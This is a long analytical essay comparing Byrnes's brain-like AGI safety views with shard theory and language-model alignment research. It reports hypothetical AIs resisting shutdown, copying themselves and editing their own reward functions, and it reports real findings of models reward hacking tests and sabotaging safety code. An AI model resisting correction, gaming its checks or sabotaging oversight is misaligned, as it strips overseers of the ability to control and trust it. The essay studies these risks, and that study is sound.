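# Steven Byrnes's brain-like AGI agenda compared with shard theory, language-model alignment and Jeff Hawkins's neuroscience

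## Byrnes's model of the brain and the risk he sees in copying it

Brain-like AGI safety is the study of how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and plans using the same methods as the human brain. No such AGI exists yet. AGI here means a machine with the general human ability to work things out and get things done, up to founding a company or inventing a science. The term "brain-like AGI" comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the problem at the Astera Institute.

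Three other research programs bear on the same problem. Shard theory, developed by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, holds that reward builds up many separate learned influences on decisions, called shards. Empirical alignment researchers train and test large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to find out what makes them behave well. Jeff Hawkins studies the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, to build intelligent machines on its principles, and he argues that such machines pose no risk of accidental catastrophe. The four disagree about where an AI's motives will come from. Byrnes argues that they will grow out of the reward function, a small piece of code that scores what happens to the AI, and that nobody yet knows how to write one that makes a machine care about people.

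### Two subsystems

Byrnes makes his case in a fifteen-part series first published in 2022. He announced a revised edition in January 2026 in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. The whole series builds on an idea from its second part, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are initially no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. In Byrnes's sense, both a neural network with random starting weights and a blank flash drive learn from scratch.

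Byrnes holds that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This part, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, consists of the cortex and striatum (about 80% of the brain) and the cerebellum (about 10%). The remainder, under 10%, is the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which the genome builds ready for use. His claim is narrower than the old "blank slate" because genes still supply the cortex with its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning, though not with what it learns.

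The third part, *Two subsystems*, likens the Steering Subsystem to the dull, specific rules in tax software. When the animal is cold, the subsystem raises goosebumps. When the animal is short of food, the subsystem makes it hungry and starts rewarding the cortex for finding something to eat. Differences in these reward signals explain how similar learning machinery can produce such different animals. A human brainstem might reward high social status, while a squirrel's might reward burying nuts.

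The division also explains why mammals process sight twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes replies that he would build an AGI the same way. A mouse has to run from an expanding dark shape overhead the first time it sees one. Its visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but which neurons do so depends on that mouse's life, so the genome cannot wire them in advance to the circuit for running away. The genome can instead wire that circuit to a fixed detector in the brainstem. However, only a learning system can come to recognize the smell of one particular tree.

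An AI programmer would face the same difficulty as the genome. In a machine that learns from scratch, abstract concepts such as "cure Alzheimer's disease" and "act ethically" would lie somewhere inside an enormous unlabeled structure that did not exist when the programmer wrote the code. There is no obvious way to write code that would make them the machine's goals.

### How well the two-part picture stands up

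Byrnes says he is unsure whether his hypothesis is mainstream, since few neuroscientists frame the question as he does. He thinks Hawkins, the AI researcher Dileep George and connectionist modelers such as Randall O'Reilly would probably support it. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker disagree, because they believe that evolution equipped the cortex with specialized modules. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining" and think of the cortex as a network that starts out partly trained.

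As part of his evidence, he cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. He also argues that a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the exact connections of the cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells. If those connections are random at a fine scale, whatever receives their output has to learn how to use it. But he writes that most of his confidence comes from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding that it kept yielding good explanations. That experience gives him a reason to keep using the hypothesis, but it is a weaker reason for anyone else, because he chose the puzzles and judged the answers.

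The best objection comes from a reader versed in neuroscience, in the comments under the same chapter. In animals that have never seen anything because their eyelids were sutured, neurons in the visual cortex already respond selectively to edges at particular angles. Byrnes gives a possible reply in a footnote, that learning can begin in the womb and spontaneous waves of activity in the retina may serve as practice data. That may well be right, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since any ability present at birth could be attributed to earlier learning. The commenter also granted that a program that learned from scratch could end up functionally very similar to the brain. This concession matters more for AI safety than the dispute about animals, because Byrnes's warning is about machines that start from random weights, and it would still apply if evolution had built some of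 these abilities into the real cortex.

Recent cell biology is consistent with Byrnes's model but doesn't settle whether it is right. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, reviewed new atlases that sort the neurons of the whole mouse brain into types by the genes they express. The hypothalamus, brainstem and neighboring deep regions have the greatest variety of types, although most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum. As neurons multiply, the number of cell types rises slowly in learning regions and fast in steering regions. Chen and Macosko infer that evolution enlarges learning regions by copying a few modules and steering regions by adding purpose-built parts. These findings are also compatible with a pretrained cortex, because a count of cell types does not reveal whether the connections among them start out random. The review is not an independent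 test either, since Chen and Macosko take the two-subsystem concept from Byrnes and thank him for help with the writing. Adam Marblestone, who calls the synthesis "remarkable" in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, is also one of Byrnes's regular collaborators and test readers.

### Reward, value and two ways to go wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. For example, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Byrnes notes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that if the signs were swapped, the same program would become extremely good at losing.

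Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. Agents therefore also learn a value function, written V, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. A standard method corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ is the one it has entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's current estimates of their value. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less, and the learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets the size of each correction. The arrow means "replace the old estimate with". The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between the estimate the agent can make after the step, r + γV(s′), and the one it had before, V(s). If V(s) is 2, r is 1, V(s′) is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the error is 1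 + 4.5 − 2 = 3.5, and the new V(s) is 2.35. Over many steps, a reward raises the estimates of earlier and earlier situations that lead to it.

Byrnes believes that the brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a model of the world and plans with it. The cortex proposes a thought or plan, a learned value function estimates how good it is, and the Steering Subsystem supplies the reward that corrects the estimate. Many neuroscientists would object. When questioned in the comments on his reward-design post, Byrnes called the claim "definitely controversial" and attributed much of the disagreement to definitions. The brain shows reinforcement as psychologists understood it long before AI existed, in that actions with good results tend to recur, but it does not run the algorithms in current AI papers.

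*The technical alignment problem*, the tenth part of the series, defines two separate faults that such a system can have. Outer misalignment means that the reward function rewards something other than what the designer intended. Inner misalignment means that the learned value function departs from the reward function, so that the agent rates a plan highly although carrying it out would earn little reward. A sales program rewarded for each completed sale would show outer misalignment if it learned to push useless goods on confused customers. It would show inner misalignment if every sale in training happened to follow a phone call and the program came to value phone calls for their own sake.

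### Why he expects inhuman motives by default

Byrnes calls the components of a reward function innate drives and sorts them into three kinds. The first kind includes drives that a machine probably needs to become intelligent, such as curiosity and perhaps a pull toward human speech and activity, at least early in training. The second kind is part of ordinary human nature but unnecessary for intelligence, and includes compassion, guilt, the sense of fairness, hunger and the fear of spiders. The third kind includes drives that have never existed before, which are possible because a programmer can reward anything that code can measure.

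Byrnes's example is a drive to increase the balance of a bank account. In *Two subsystems*, he says that a machine-learning researcher asked to build a money-making AI by reinforcement learning would surely use a reward function that involves the balance. Such a function is easy to write, and it works at first because a weak agent can raise the balance only in the ways its makers had in mind. A more capable agent finds other ways, such as borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website. A still more capable agent can work out that the balance will stop rising if someone switches the agent off, so it has a reason to resist. Its makers need not have given it a desire for power, because very different goals tend to call for the same means, including survival, money and influence. This tendency is called instrumental convergence.

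The evidence favors Byrnes on how programmers design reward functions. Booth, Knox and colleagues report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that experts typically design them by ad hoc trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to the reward functions in published research on self-driving and found flaws in almost all of them. Neither paper addresses the more alarming claim that a capable agent would follow a bad reward function to catastrophe. Whether it would depends on what the agent comes to value during training, a point on which shard theorists disagree with Byrnes.

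Byrnes does not think intelligence could bring good motives with it, and his announcement of the 2026 revision gives several reasons. If the reward function of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, always returned zero, the program would act at random forever and never start to pursue justice. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that direct parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression.

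His best-known argument on this point starts from high-functioning sociopaths. They master language, science and elaborate planning, and can answer questions about ethics correctly, yet they are not motivated to act ethically. He concludes that social instincts are unnecessary for general intelligence, but his evidence does not support so strong a claim. It rests on his own acquaintance with a couple of such people, and he concedes that they have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. He adds people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a patient without an amygdala, but they too have some social drives, even if they differ from the average. All of these people also grew up among others with the usual instincts, who taught them to speak and built the institutions they use. No one has observed a society of only sociopaths, so these cases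 cannot show that one would have invented science.

They do support the narrower claim that an individual can be highly capable without the particular drives behind compassion and guilt, which is enough for Byrnes's warning. A machine that took an interest in people, as a con artist does, would satisfy the objection and still be dangerous.

### What he proposes

Byrnes wants researchers to figure out how human social instincts work, as a possible source of reward functions for AI. *Reward Function Design*, his introduction to the topic, treats those instincts as an existence proof, because the brain learns from reward and many people still turn out kind. He also calls for a field devoted to reward functions. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has only a few paragraphs about them, with the rest covering how to maximize them. In the discussion of his proposal, he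 counts existing work on curiosity and on inferring rewards from human behavior as part of the field.

In a comment on the same subject, Byrnes argues that engineers who could express the motive they want perfectly in code would not need a reward function, because they could give that motive directly to the planner. Reward is an indirect tool for cases where the goal is easier to teach than to write down.

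The distinction Byrnes cares about most is between "behaviorist" and non-behaviorist rewards. A behaviorist reward depends only on outward actions and the state of the world, such as winning at chess or balancing a pole. Nearly all published reward functions are of this type. If a programmer tries to punish lying with a behaviorist reward, the reward function can respond only to lies that are detected, so it actually penalizes getting caught. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity is one example, and another would be a system that reads the agent's internal states and uses them in the reward. In the alignment chapter, Byrnes says he now believes that behaviorist rewards always lead to severe misalignment in brain-like AGI and that non-behaviorist rewards are the only hope, though he grants that many plans using them would fail too.

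Byrnes has no finished plan. *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, sketches two approaches. One would give the AI chosen desires directly, but he worries that they would not last as it kept learning. The other would put something like human social instincts into the reward function. His main doubt about this one is that the instincts may produce good behavior only in beings that think at human speed and live in a human society where no one holds overwhelming power, and an AGI might meet neither condition.

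Byrnes describes brain-like AGI as a threat model. He expects someone to eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the brain's main learning algorithm, and he wants a safe reward function to be published by then. He would also like the details of the cortex to be worked out as late as possible. In the January 2026 revision of *Two subsystems*, he expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could take less time or more.

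Byrnes holds his estimate of the danger just as loosely. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, in February 2026, the podcast host Liron Shapira asked for his "P(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity. Byrnes said that if he had to pick a number it would be ninety percent, but he disliked the question and said the figure needed all sorts of caveats. He said he has a hard time imagining things going well, but "that's partly about me and not ...".

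## Shard theory and Byrnes on how reward shapes values

Turner and Pope start from nearly the same picture of the brain as Byrnes, but they are much less alarmed. Turner has put the chance of a huge catastrophe on AI's current course at 5 to 15 percent, compared with Byrnes's 90 percent. Part of the gap comes from different guesses about what kind of AI people will build and how society will respond. The two sides also disagree about whether a mind that learns from reward would end up with values that closely track the reward or keep whatever values it happened to form along the way.

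### How a shard forms

In *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how people acquire their values. They studied people because humans are the only known general intelligence that develops values humans can live with. The central essay, "The shard theory of human values", assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out random, that the brain learns to predict what it will sense next, and that it also learns from reward, using reward circuits that the genome builds.

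Pope and Turner's main example is a small child drinking juice. At first the child gets the juice more or less by accident. Tasting the sugar triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to it, such as reaching out when a juice pouch is close by. Researchers call this credit assignment. Later, once the child knows the house, this learned influence also favors plans, such as fetching a pouch from another room.

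The result is a juice shard. It becomes active in situations like those where juice brought reward, and it "bids" for plans the child expects to lead to juice. Other shards bid for other things, and together the shards determine what the child does. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Turner then worked, gives a social example. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. These thoughts grow into a lasting influence in favor of friendship.

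The bidding has a parallel in biology. In Stephan Guyenet's account of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, several brain regions send competing bids to the striatum, which lets the strongest bid control the muscles. This is evidence about how an animal chooses between actions, but not about where the animal's values come from.

If values form this way, a person need not want reward, as Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He says training on reward does not usually produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. When someone eats pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, which were mostly about the friends, the shop and the slice. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them.

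Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could seize the button. But training has strengthened only its tendencies to spot trash and put it away, so it would judge seizing the button to be a bad plan, because a robot that came to care about the button would stop collecting trash.

The argument works best where doing the task and getting the reward almost always go together. If human raters score an AI's answers, the AI can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the raters will like than by doing the task, so training keeps favoring thoughts about the score. Turner expects an agent to come to value something like trash collection before it learns to pursue reward. He allows that reward may become a secondary value, as it seems to be for many people, and he says he holds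 this model weakly.

In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act without giving it an explicit model of the world to plan with. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would have such a model and would judge its plans with a value function. The original text suggests that the main lessons apply more widely, but the essay does not prove that they apply to brain-like AGI.

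### What Byrnes accepts

Byrnes agrees that an agent need not aim at reward. In the discussion under Turner's essay, he said he would have written about model-based agents and would have softened the claim that they "won't" try to maximize reward to "won't necessarily". In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he asks whether a woman named Carol will take cocaine. He says this depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her when it comes to mind, which is a separate question from whether cocaine would bring her reward or whether she expects it to.

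Byrnes does not expect every powerful mind to pursue a single goal either. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asked whether superhuman AI will be a ruthless, coherent optimizer or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes takes a position between the two. He expects a superintelligence to have some desires about the distant future, because without them it would accomplish little, but he thinks it could also care about how it acts along the way, as people do. He still predicts it will be ruthless unless someone invents a better reward function.

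The two sides also share their neuroscience. Turner cites Byrnes's work on social instincts as a source. Byrnes has said he thinks shard theory drew heavily on his chapter about learning from scratch, though he worried that its version left something out.

### How much the genome can specify

Turner and Byrnes agree that neither a programmer nor the genome can know in advance where a learned concept will end up. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner infers that the genome cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes people afraid. He thinks innate circuits also cannot detect many other things, including thoughts about one's family and the belief that someone else has higher status. The genome can work only with signals whose location it fixes in advance, such as those from the retina, so it could build a detector for cute faces.

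Byrnes thinks evolution found a way around this obstacle. In a comment on *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of shard theory by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, he responded to Turner's claim about death with "I'm not sure I would have said it that way". He also guessed that describing the brain's innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions.

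Byrnes describes a way around this problem in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The brainstem has crude built-in detectors for human faces, voices and touch. Another circuit learns to predict, from activity elsewhere in the brain, when those detectors will fire. Once it has learned this, it also responds when someone merely thinks about an absent person. The Steering Subsystem can use this response, which Byrnes now calls "the social attention reflex", in computing reward. The circuit learns only while real people are present, so people do not lose their concern for absent friends just because they could cheat those friends without penalty.

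This mechanism appears to avoid one of Turner's best arguments, though Byrnes does not present it as a reply to Turner. Turner points out that the cortex is organized differently in people blind from birth, so a circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in one fixed place would miss it. Yet blind people care about others. In a blind child, Byrnes's circuit could learn from voices and touch, and it would locate the concept wherever it had formed.

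Turner initially gave an 8% chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, then lowered it to 3%. A later critic argued that old brain regions already give the genome such access, since just thinking about a dangerous person with a weapon triggers the body's fear response. Turner conceded that the genome might have more access than he had thought, but he knew of no evidence that it can access abstract concepts.

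That evidence is still missing. The rodent parenting cells that Byrnes cites suggest that some social drives are innate, but not that an innate circuit responds to thoughts about absent individuals. A reader of Byrnes's essay also argued that for most of history, people lived beside slaves and watched them suffer, and almost nobody objected. The reader concluded that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning. People could still have an innate capacity for compassion, but it evidently does not determine by itself whom they feel compassion for.

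The two positions are closer than Turner's title suggests, because the friendship example also needs a brain that finds a friend's smile rewarding, which is already a social drive. They still differ on how to design an AI. Byrnes thinks someone has to discover the particular drives behind compassion and norm-following, which he estimates would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Shard theory gives more reason to hope that simple rewards would be enough if the AI had the right experiences while its values formed.

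### Whether early values last

A made-up example shows how the two sides can agree on the learning rule and still expect different things. Suppose each episode has one step, so no later reward counts, and the learning rate is 0.5. The standard update is then V ← V + 0.5(r − V), which moves the value halfway to the latest reward each episode.

| Option | Rewards received | Value after each trial |
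|---|---|---|
| Juice, starting at 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.44, 0.22 |
| Drug, never tried, starting at −1 | none | stays at −1 |
| Drug, tried twice, starting at −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0.5 |

Byrnes can cite the juice example, in which three rewards built up a strong liking and two disappointments removed most of it. A brain-like AGI would keep learning while in use, so its reward function would keep correcting its value function. He writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that whatever the AI does "immediately stops being out-of-distribution", meaning that it now resembles something the AI has learned from. He thinks researchers who study language models overlook this because they picture a system that is trained first and then deployed with fixed values.

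Turner can use cocaine as an example. A person who foresees addiction can refuse the first dose, so the reward never changes what they want. Some textbook methods are mathematically guaranteed to find the most rewarding behavior, even if that means crossing the world to take cocaine. That guarantee assumes that the agent eventually tries everything, which real agents do not do.

Byrnes grants this too, and calls it "deliberate incomplete exploration". For example, he has never smoked because he does not want to get addicted. He makes one other exception to the rule that reward corrects mistaken values, for irreversible actions. If an AI copies itself onto other computers or edits its own reward function, correction comes too late. These exceptions cover a small share of what an agent does, but they include the actions people worry about most, so continual learning offers little protection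 against those actions.

Much therefore depends on what an AI values when it becomes able to protect its values. Turner has proposed training an AI to care about diamonds early on, in the hope that it will later understand itself well enough to stop its values from drifting. Byrnes cites this plan in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* as one of several in which an AI guards good motives. An AI could also use this ability to keep bad motives. In the discussion of Turner's essay on reward, Byrnes was glad that agents might avoid addiction to reward, but "very unhappy" that they might lock in their values before the programmers had got them right.

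He also concedes that the result would be hard to predict. If, partway through training, an AI stops its desires from changing, those desires may depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random numbers that started the process. This is close to what shard theorists expect. Byrnes calls this unpredictability a minor problem compared with the other dangers of halting the process early. One is that fuzzy concepts such as "human flourishing" may come to mean something else as the AI learns more.

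The example also gives juice a single number, but it matters to shard theory that a child could come to value the sweetness, the pouch or the parent who brings it. If juice stops being rewarding at home, the child may still want it at a grandparent's house. How far each correction spreads depends on how the brain generalizes, and neither side has a worked-out account of that.

### What childhood suggests

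The best evidence that values keep changing comes from research on families. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes compares two stories. In the first, children learn patterns of thought and behavior and keep them for life. In the second, people go on learning, and as adults they settle into whatever suits their innate reward function in adult circumstances. He does not mention shard theory, but the first story, if generally true, would favor the idea that early rewards leave lasting values.

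Byrnes prefers the second story. Heritability studies find that genes predict a good deal of adult personality, while differences in parenting within the normal range predict little. As he recalls the research, parents do affect how their children behave, but the effect fades as the children grow up. He suggests that new jobs, friends and places "shake the jar", so people eventually find ways of living that suit them better.

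Parents are also weak trainers. In Byrnes's illustration, a child who enjoys defiant thoughts can get that reward thousands of times a day. A parent offers praise only a few times, cannot see what the child is thinking, and may give praise that the child does not find rewarding.

In *The heritability of human values*, Miller instead uses the same research to argue against shard theory as a whole, as if heritable values could not also be learned. Turner and Byrnes both reject that inference. Turner notes that mathematical skill appears to be heritable too, though our ancestors faced little pressure to evolve it. Byrnes adds that people inherit different reward functions, so the same learning process will lead them to different values.

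Family studies are evidence against the idea that particular lessons from parents last a lifetime. They provide much less evidence about values that nearly all children acquire, because they measure differences between people. If almost every child learned to care about a friend and kept that value for life, the lesson would hardly show up in the statistics.

Byrnes's other evidence is weaker. He cites the rise in American support for same-sex marriage, but he overstates it by saying that almost nobody now opposes it, and some of the rise came from younger people replacing older ones. He admits that childhood accents persist and phobias sometimes do. A fear of spiders can survive thousands of harmless encounters, because the fear makes each encounter unpleasant and so seems to confirm that spiders are bad. One commenter added that even if a person can in principle reach any set of values,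 they may not live long enough to do so. Byrnes is probably right that most habits stay open to change, but even a few exceptions would matter if they included an AI's most important goals.

### The evolution analogy

People who expect alignment to fail suddenly often cite human history as a precedent. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, yet modern people use contraception. On this view, human abilities grew rapidly and human behavior diverged from what selection had favored, and the same could happen to an AI. Researchers call this a "sharp left turn".

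Pope argues that this history is poor evidence about AI in "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI", one of the founding essays by him and his colleagues, and he extended the argument in 2023. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through genomes that build the reward circuits and learning rules that shape a person's values over a lifetime, while AI training acts directly on the network that will make the decisions. Pope therefore thinks it is better to compare the rewards a person receives with the values that person forms, which match much more closely.

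Pope also argues that the leap in human abilities came from culture. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once humans could pass on what they learned, knowledge accumulated, and progress became far faster than genetic change. AI training already keeps what it learns from one step to the next, so Pope thinks AI has no similar gain left to make.

Turner also uses evolution, but more narrowly, to answer people who reason that if training selects for reward, it must produce agents that want reward. He argues that evolution selected for descendants without producing animals that want descendants above all. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule, even if evolution is a bad guide to AI in other respects.

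Byrnes agrees with Pope that AI programmers will be in a different position from evolution. *Foom & Doom 2* makes this point against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic researcher who often appeals to evolution. Evolution had to shape behavior in two steps: it designed innate drives, and those drives then shaped behavior. Programmers will choose the drives themselves, so only the second step remains indirect. Byrnes thinks this probably makes the problem easier, but that one step is enough to cause disaster if nobody knows what reward function to write.

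Byrnes also has another reason to expect a leap, and it does not depend on how wasteful evolution was. People generate new ideas, keep the ones that work, and build on them without limit. An AI that could do this would go far beyond what its makers taught it, and its view of its options would change along the way. Good intentions it had at one point might not last. In January 2025 Byrnes judged that public AI models could not yet do this to any significant degree. Pope's argument therefore removes one reason to expect a sudden failure but does not address this one, which concerns machines that learn differently from those Pope had in mind.

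### The maze network and afterward

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and colleagues looked for shards inside an artificial network. They had invited readers to predict the results in advance. Other researchers had trained the network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

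Turner's team found eleven channels (groups of artificial neurons) whose activity tracked the cheese's position. They could steer the mouse toward other squares by manually changing that activity, though not reliably. They concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on context.

Shard theory would lead us to expect this result, but this was an easy test. The small network had been trained with cheese in only one region, so nothing in its training distinguished the two goals. The team also studied it after its weights were fixed, so the experiment could not show whether further rewards would have removed the pull toward the corner. Byrnes's disagreement with shard theory is largely about that kind of further learning.

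Shard theory's vocabulary spread among alignment researchers, but it did not become a mathematical theory with precise predictions. Critics complained that most of its true claims were already familiar under other names. Turner and Pope turned to language models. Turner helped develop activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding to its internal activity, much as his team had done with the mouse. Pope and Nora Belrose defended a hopeful view of alignment in "AI is easy to control".

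The argument about reward has lasted longer. By 2025 language models were often cheating on their training tasks, and people asked Turner whether this meant that reward was the models' goal after all. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, replied in December 2025 that it did not, because in nearly all the known cases a model had found an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into its code. His 2022 essay had argued against a different idea, that trained systems want reward for its own sake. In early 2026 other researchers were still publishing work on when reward-seeking emerges.

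The distinction is sound, but it does little to ease Byrnes's main worry. An agent that cheats because cheating has worked before can do serious harm without thinking about reward.

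## Language-model alignment and why Byrnes doubts it will transfer

The language models that cheat on their training tasks are also the systems that most alignment researchers study, because they are the most capable AI in existence and researchers can run experiments on them that nobody can run on brain-like AGI. A team can test a model in thousands of situations, count how often it misbehaves, change the training and count again.

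Language models also follow instructions more sensibly than many theorists had feared. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes gives the example of asking a coding assistant to make sure a program file has no memory leaks. The assistant could satisfy the literal request by deleting all the code, but it rarely does. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes quotes the researcher Matthew Barnett, who took GPT-4's common sense as evidence that conveying human values to a machine is easier than pessimists had claimed.

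Pope and Belrose made the broader case in "AI is easy to control" (2023), where they put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1 percent. They argued that developers can read and alter every connection in a network and test it in as many simulated situations as they like. Parents have no such power over a child, yet most children turn out decent. They also expected models to pick up human values early, because ordinary text is full of moral judgments.

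Byrnes replied within days in "Thoughts on 'AI is easy to control' by Pope & Belrose". He said that competition between developers could lead to disaster even if control were technically easy. His main objection was that almost all of Pope and Belrose's essay would have to be discarded if future AI learned substantially differently from language models.

Methods for language models have improved since then. "Teaching Claude Why" (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compared several kinds of training on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, by measuring how often each version misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on this test to about zero. It also helped to train on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test reduced misbehavior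 there but did not improve results in separate audits.

This is good evidence that training can do more than teach a model to pass one test. It also fits Byrnes's view that a story about a well-behaved AI can improve a language model because the model already imitates behavior described in text. He doubts that a brain-like AGI would do the same.

### Where a language model's decency comes from

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes starts by asking why an AI produces a particular piece of skillful behavior. For a language model, he answers, the main reason is that a person would have produced something like it in a similar situation. The model learns during pretraining to predict what comes next in human text, and when someone uses it, its predictions become its output. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" or, more plainly, imitative learning.

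Unlike a pretrained model, a person needs a motive to imitate someone. A child who hears a word has to want to say it, and she also has to work out how to move her own mouth to do so. Byrnes points out that someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and avoid it if someone they despise does.

Human habits and desires shape the text people write, so a model that reproduces that text tends to reproduce them too. Most people who act kindly are not hiding a plan to betray someone, and Byrnes thinks it is reasonable to conclude the same about a language model that acts kindly and gets its behavior mostly from human text. He allows for exceptions, because models do not always generalize as people do and their training text includes a lot of fiction.

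A brain-like AGI would get its behavior from reward. Byrnes imagines it watching a man stand in line for ice cream. It would learn what the man wants, how the line works and that nobody minds his being there. That knowledge wouldn't make it want to stand in line unless it already wanted ice cream. Without something like human social instincts, Byrnes expects it to treat people as one more complicated mechanism to exploit.

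The argument is a good reason not to assume that a machine trained only by reward will behave as well as Claude does. How far it applies to future AI depends on whether developers leave imitation out of training.

### Counting what pretraining contributes

Byrnes attributes 99% of a language model's competence to imitation and 1% to later training. He supports this with a "somewhat-made-up" example, the chance that a model will correctly prove a difficult theorem. The later training has two stages. In feedback training, people or other models rate the model's answers. In training on checkable tasks, the model earns reward for results a computer can verify, such as code that passes its tests.

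| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in powers of ten | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 47 | 95% |
| After feedback training | 1% | 1 | 2% |
| After training on checkable tasks | 30% | 1.5 | 3% |

Pretraining raises the chance from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻³, which is 47 of the total gain of about 49.5 powers of ten, or 95%. Byrnes's figure of 99% would require a starting chance of about 10⁻²⁵⁰. That is not absurd, since a random network would be even less likely to write a full page of correct proof. But the percentage then depends on the length of the proof, so neither figure measures how much of a model's ability comes from imitation in general.

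On a linear scale, the later stages look far more important. They raise the model's success rate from one in a thousand attempts to three in ten, which could be enough to make it useful.

A small share of the gain could also change a model's character. Suppose 1 in 100 of the behavior patterns left by pretraining would turn treacherous given the chance, and the rest would stay decent. If training made the treacherous ones a hundred times more likely relative to the others, their share would rise to about half. That increase is two powers of ten, and the later stages in Byrnes's example provide about two and a half.

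Byrnes has some evidence that the later stages of training mostly select among abilities the model already has. Yue and colleagues (2025), in "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?", found that base models given enough attempts could solve as many problems as models with additional reinforcement learning, or more. Byrnes cites the paper but is unsure how far to trust its numbers. He also says his rule of thumb may fail if companies greatly expand this kind of training, and that people should then worry more about deception.

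### What more reinforcement learning does

Byrnes predicts that more training on checkable tasks will make language models less trustworthy. He sorts their behavior after pretraining into three groups: decent behavior that stays decent, decent behavior that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and behavior that is rude or incoherent. Feedback training removes most of the third group but doesn't change the balance between the first two, because raters cannot tell them apart. Training on checkable tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating, and Byrnes expects it to favor the second group.

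He describes this as an exchange rate, in which developers give up some trustworthiness to gain competence. They can reduce the loss by fixing tasks that reward cheating, but he does not know whether they can eliminate it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary feedback training restored good behavior in conversation, but some misbehavior remained when the model worked as an agent.

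The experiment supports Byrnes's prediction that rewarding success by any means can make a model misbehave more widely. But his explanation does not account for the remedy that MacDiarmid's team found. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. The reward was the same, so reward alone cannot explain the difference. The model had probably learned from human text that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, and the instruction broke that association. If so, both the wider misbehavior and the remedy depended on pretraining, and the result is weak evidence about a machine that was never pretrained.

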